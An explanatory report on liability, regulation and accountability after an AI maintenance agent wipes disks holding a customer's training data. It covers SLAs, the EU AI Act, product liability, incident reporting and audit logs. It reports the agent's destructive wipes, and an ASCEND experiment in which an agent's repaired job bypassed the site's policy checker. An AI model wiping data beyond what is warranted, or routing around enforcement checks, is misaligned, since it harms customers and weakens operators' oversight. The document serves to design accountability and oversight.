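In a service-level agreement, an operator commits to a figure such as the share of time a node will be available. If it misses the figure, it usually owes the customer a credit against future bills. Suppose this operator commits to 99.5% availability a month and credits 10% of a node's monthly fee if it falls short. The 12 nodes were out of service for six hours, so they were available for 99.2% of the month. At $14,400 per node per month, the credit is $17,280, less than 3% of the loss.

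Cloud contracts commonly make credits the only remedy for downtime, exclude liability for lost data, and cap other liability at the fees for the past 12 months. In this case the exclusion for lost data would help the operator, but the cap wouldn't, because the customer pays about 22 million dollars a year.

Liability caps matter more further up the chain. If the vendor charges 240,000 dollars a year and caps its liability at that amount, an operator that compensates the customer in full still bears at least 374,000 dollars. The vendor may recover even less from the model's developer. Because caps depend on fees, the supplier of a cheap component bears little of the risk, however much damage the component can do.

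Lenovo's server plan offers a four-hour response, but the small print reads, "Response time is a target, not a guaranteed commitment," so a customer whose technician arrives after nine hours probably can't claim anything. Lenovo does commit to a six-hour repair, but the announcement doesn't specify what it owes if the repair takes longer.

A hardware warranty typically covers a defective part but not the work lost when it fails. No part was defective in the example, so the customer and the operator would get nothing under the warranty. Warranties may also require approved parts or authorised technicians, and the operator could lose its cover if an agent orders repairs without checking these conditions.

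Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the limits its standard terms place on liability for other losses generally have to be reasonable. US courts mostly enforce the limits companies agreed to. In most states, the "economic loss rule" also stops a customer from getting around those limits by suing in negligence for purely financial harm. No reported judgment appears to address whether a provider can rely on an exclusion for lost data when its own maintenance agent deleted the data.

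The companies could avoid much of this argument by agreeing in advance on a few specific points:

- which actions the agent may take without approval, and who may change its limits
- whether it may ever wipe a disk that holds customer data
- how much notice the vendor gives before it changes the model
- who keeps the logs, and how quickly the others can see them.

### When a maintenance agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

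The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists in Annex III. The list includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which can cover cloud services and data centres.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

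The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published before that amendment became law, interpret the term narrowly. An AI system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Detecting the need for maintenance can count, but only if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm or damage. A backup system that would prevent the harm weighs against the classification. The table applies these criteria to maintenance agents, but only its first row comes directly from the draft's examples.

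| What the agent does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Manages trouble tickets or predicts network load | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Drains, restarts or reinstalls nodes | Probably not | It protects the service, not the building or the people in it |
| Detects worn power or cooling parts that could start a fire | Possibly | The answer may depend on whether a separate system would prevent the fire |
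| Cuts the power when coolant leaks | Probably | It resembles the draft's "safe stop" and its fire-alarm controller |
| Can restore power to a server under repair | Unclear | It protects nobody, but its failure could injure a technician |

The last row shows a gap between the law and the draft. The law's amended definition includes components whose failure endangers people, while the draft's test is whether a component has a protective function. An agent with remote control of the power could therefore be high-risk under the wording of the law alone, even if its maker sells it as an efficiency tool.

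For the agent to be high-risk, the draft also requires a member state to have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, so the same agent may be high-risk in one data centre and not in another. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, operators don't have to tell their suppliers about the designation and can instead demand compliance when they buy the system. A vendor may therefore never learn whether a customer's use of its agent is high-risk.

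None of this is settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission had not adopted them by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

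### What oversight and logging would involve

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Agents in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change, but if it does, few agents will stay exempt for long.

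Article 26 of the Act requires an operator that uses a high-risk agent to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Article 14 requires the agent's maker to design it so that those people can monitor, override and stop it. Neither article requires a person to approve each action. The Act does require two people to confirm a match in some uses of biometric identification, which suggests that its drafters left out a general approval requirement deliberately. An agent that drains nodes and reports afterwards could therefore comply, as long as someone can step in.

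The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. As evidence of oversight, it expects a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The agent also has to log events automatically, and the operator has to keep the logs for at least six months. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the operator's control. If the vendor stores them on its own servers, the operator needs a contract that gives it access. The operator must also tell affected workers and their representatives that it uses the system, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

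The Omnibus requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the developer of a language model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for a breach at 15 million euros or 3% of turnover. In the dispute, a vendor with such an agreement would be better able to find out how the model had changed, though the agreement wouldn't decide who pays.

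The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. Vendors are designing agents before the details of the rules exist.

The US and the UK have no general equivalent. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, but its scope is much narrower.

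### Injured technicians and product liability

An employer can't transfer its duty to protect technicians to the agent that controls the power. The US rules on electrical work (29 CFR 1910.333) don't allow push buttons, interlocks or other control-circuit devices to be the only means of cutting the power. Configuring the agent to leave a server alone would presumably not meet this requirement, but unplugging the server and keeping control of the plug would. In the UK, the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 require adequate precautions against equipment becoming live again during the work. EU Directive 2009/104/EC requires work equipment to have clearly identifiable means of isolating it from all its energy sources.

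An injured technician in the US normally receives workers' compensation regardless of fault but can't sue the employer for negligence. The technician may still be able to bring a claim against the agent's vendor.

In the EU, such a claim will become easier under the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so the vendor counts as a manufacturer. The technician has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two, but not negligence. If the vendor refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes the product was defective. The vendor can't exclude this liability by contract.

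The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to function, which seems to fit a model running on the developer's servers. No court has ruled on this, since the directive is only now taking effect.

The customer who lost the training run can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the rules exclude data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for those purposes. But if a manufacturer's repair software deletes family photographs from a home user's PC, the owner could claim the cost of restoring them.

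The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets injured people claim without proving negligence, but it is unclear whether software on its own is a "product" under the Act. In 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of the Act. US courts applying state law have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product.

### Who has to report the incident

Some operators have to tell a regulator about a serious failure even if nobody attacked them. The table lists the main rules. (How the agent's own reports reach the operator's staff is a separate matter.)

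| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Does an agent's mistake count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud and data-centre providers, among others | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | Yes, if it is serious enough |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Yes, even at a supplier |
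| Bank notification rule (US) | Banks | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | Yes, if it causes serious disruption |
| SEC rules (US) | Listed companies | 4 business days after deciding that an incident is material | Only if it is an "unauthorised occurrence", which can be accidental |
| NIS Regulations 2018 (UK) | Cloud providers, among others | 72 hours after learning of the incident | Yes, if the impact is substantial |

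NIS2 also requires a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The lost training run would probably not reach the reporting thresholds. For a cloud provider, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets these at, for example, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, or limited availability for more than 5% of its EU users for over an hour. A direct financial loss of more than 500,000 euros also counts, but only if the provider bears it, and here the customer does unless the operator pays.

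The same regulation exempts the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance. A repair that an agent chooses overnight isn't scheduled in any ordinary sense, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the exemption. Regulators have yet to clarify whether it covers such repairs.

Under DORA, a bank that buys computing services from another company remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. If its cloud provider runs a maintenance agent, the bank therefore needs the provider's account of a failure within hours.

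In the US, a 2022 law called CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once the implementing rule takes effect. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend existing rules to data centres and require a first notice within 24 hours.

### The record that an investigator needs

Each company in the dispute relies on a claim about what happened, and six kinds of record would test those claims.

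| Record | What it would show in the dispute |
|---|---|
| Signals that the agent received | Whether the driver's error codes were its only evidence |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Whether a recent change by the vendor or developer altered its behaviour |
| The model's stated reasoning | Whether it considered a driver bug |
| Exact commands, with times and targets | Which nodes it wiped, and in what order |
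| Permissions in force | Who allowed wipes, and who raised the limit to 10% |
| Result | Which data was lost, and whether the nodes had been healthy |

The stated reasoning is the least reliable of the six, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced its output. It is still worth keeping, since the vendor will find it hard to argue that the agent considered the new driver if the text never mentions it.

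Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026), in *ASCEND*, describe an experiment that shows how much a gap in the record can matter. The agent they tested runs scientific jobs on university clusters from a researcher's laptop. They planted a software bug in a job on two GPUs, and the job failed after 2 minutes and 47 seconds. A corrected version, with one line changed, started 29 seconds after the log recorded the failure.

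The researchers observed no human steps in those 29 seconds, but they kept no transcript of the agent's session or log of its tool calls. They have both versions of the program, the job logs and the change itself. These files show that the job was repaired, but the researchers acknowledge that they "neither confirm nor refute" that the agent did it alone. The demonstration used a planted bug and gives no evidence about hardware repair.

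ASCEND has two further gaps that would matter in a dispute. Its agent works through the researcher's own account, so a cluster's records may not distinguish the agent's commands from the researcher's. A maintenance agent should have its own account. The system also includes a program that checks jobs against the site's rules. In a separate test, this checker rejected 29 of 30 deliberate violations and held the other for approval. But the agent submitted the repaired job by the ordinary route, which bypassed the checker. A record of permissions is useful only if every command must pass through the system that enforces them.

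Neither the agent nor the company that might be blamed should be able to edit the record of the agent's actions. An operator can copy each event to separate storage as it occurs, and give the customer a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal later changes. The AI Act's minimum storage period of six months is too short for most disputes. Under the new EU directive, an injured person has three years to claim from when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. In England, the deadline to sue for breach of contract is normally six years after the breach.

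### A named person for each class of action

A company can have a complete record and still fail to act on it because everyone assumes somebody else is in charge of the agent. One remedy is to name a person for each class of action, such as drains, restarts, disk wipes and physical repairs. That person would set the limits, read the reports and have the authority to stop the agent.

Naming a responsible person helps mainly before anything goes wrong. In the example, somebody raised the limit from 5% to 10%. If that change had required a signature from the person responsible for disk wipes, they would have had a reason to ask what was on the disks. After an incident, the customer and the regulator also know whom to question.

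The objection is that such a person can become a scapegoat. A cluster with 80 failures a day produces far more repairs than one person can review, and many happen at night. Blaming an engineer for a wipe at three in the morning would be unfair, draw attention away from the vendor that shipped a dangerous default, and give engineers a reason to hide mistakes. A company might even appoint someone junior to take the blame.

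Calling someone accountable doesn't in itself give them control over repairs. Lenovo's server plan comes with a designated manager whom the company calls "a single point of accountability". The manager's listed duties are onboarding, reporting and service reviews. Lenovo doesn't mention whether the manager can stop its software from opening a case or ordering a part.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a better model, though it applies to AI developers, not data-centre operators. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power the work requires. For disk wipes, the owner might be the head of storage, who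 sets the rules. An engineer on each shift would monitor the agent, an auditor from another department would check that the rules work, and a senior manager would oversee all three.

On balance, naming a person is worthwhile if that person answers for the rules the agent follows and not for each repair. The person responsible for the rule on disk wipes should have to explain why the agent could wipe a disk without asking, and should be able to withdraw that permission the same day. The company should still pay for the damage, because it chose to run the agent and can insure against its mistakes. If the responsible person asked for a safer limit and management refused, the record should include that refusal.
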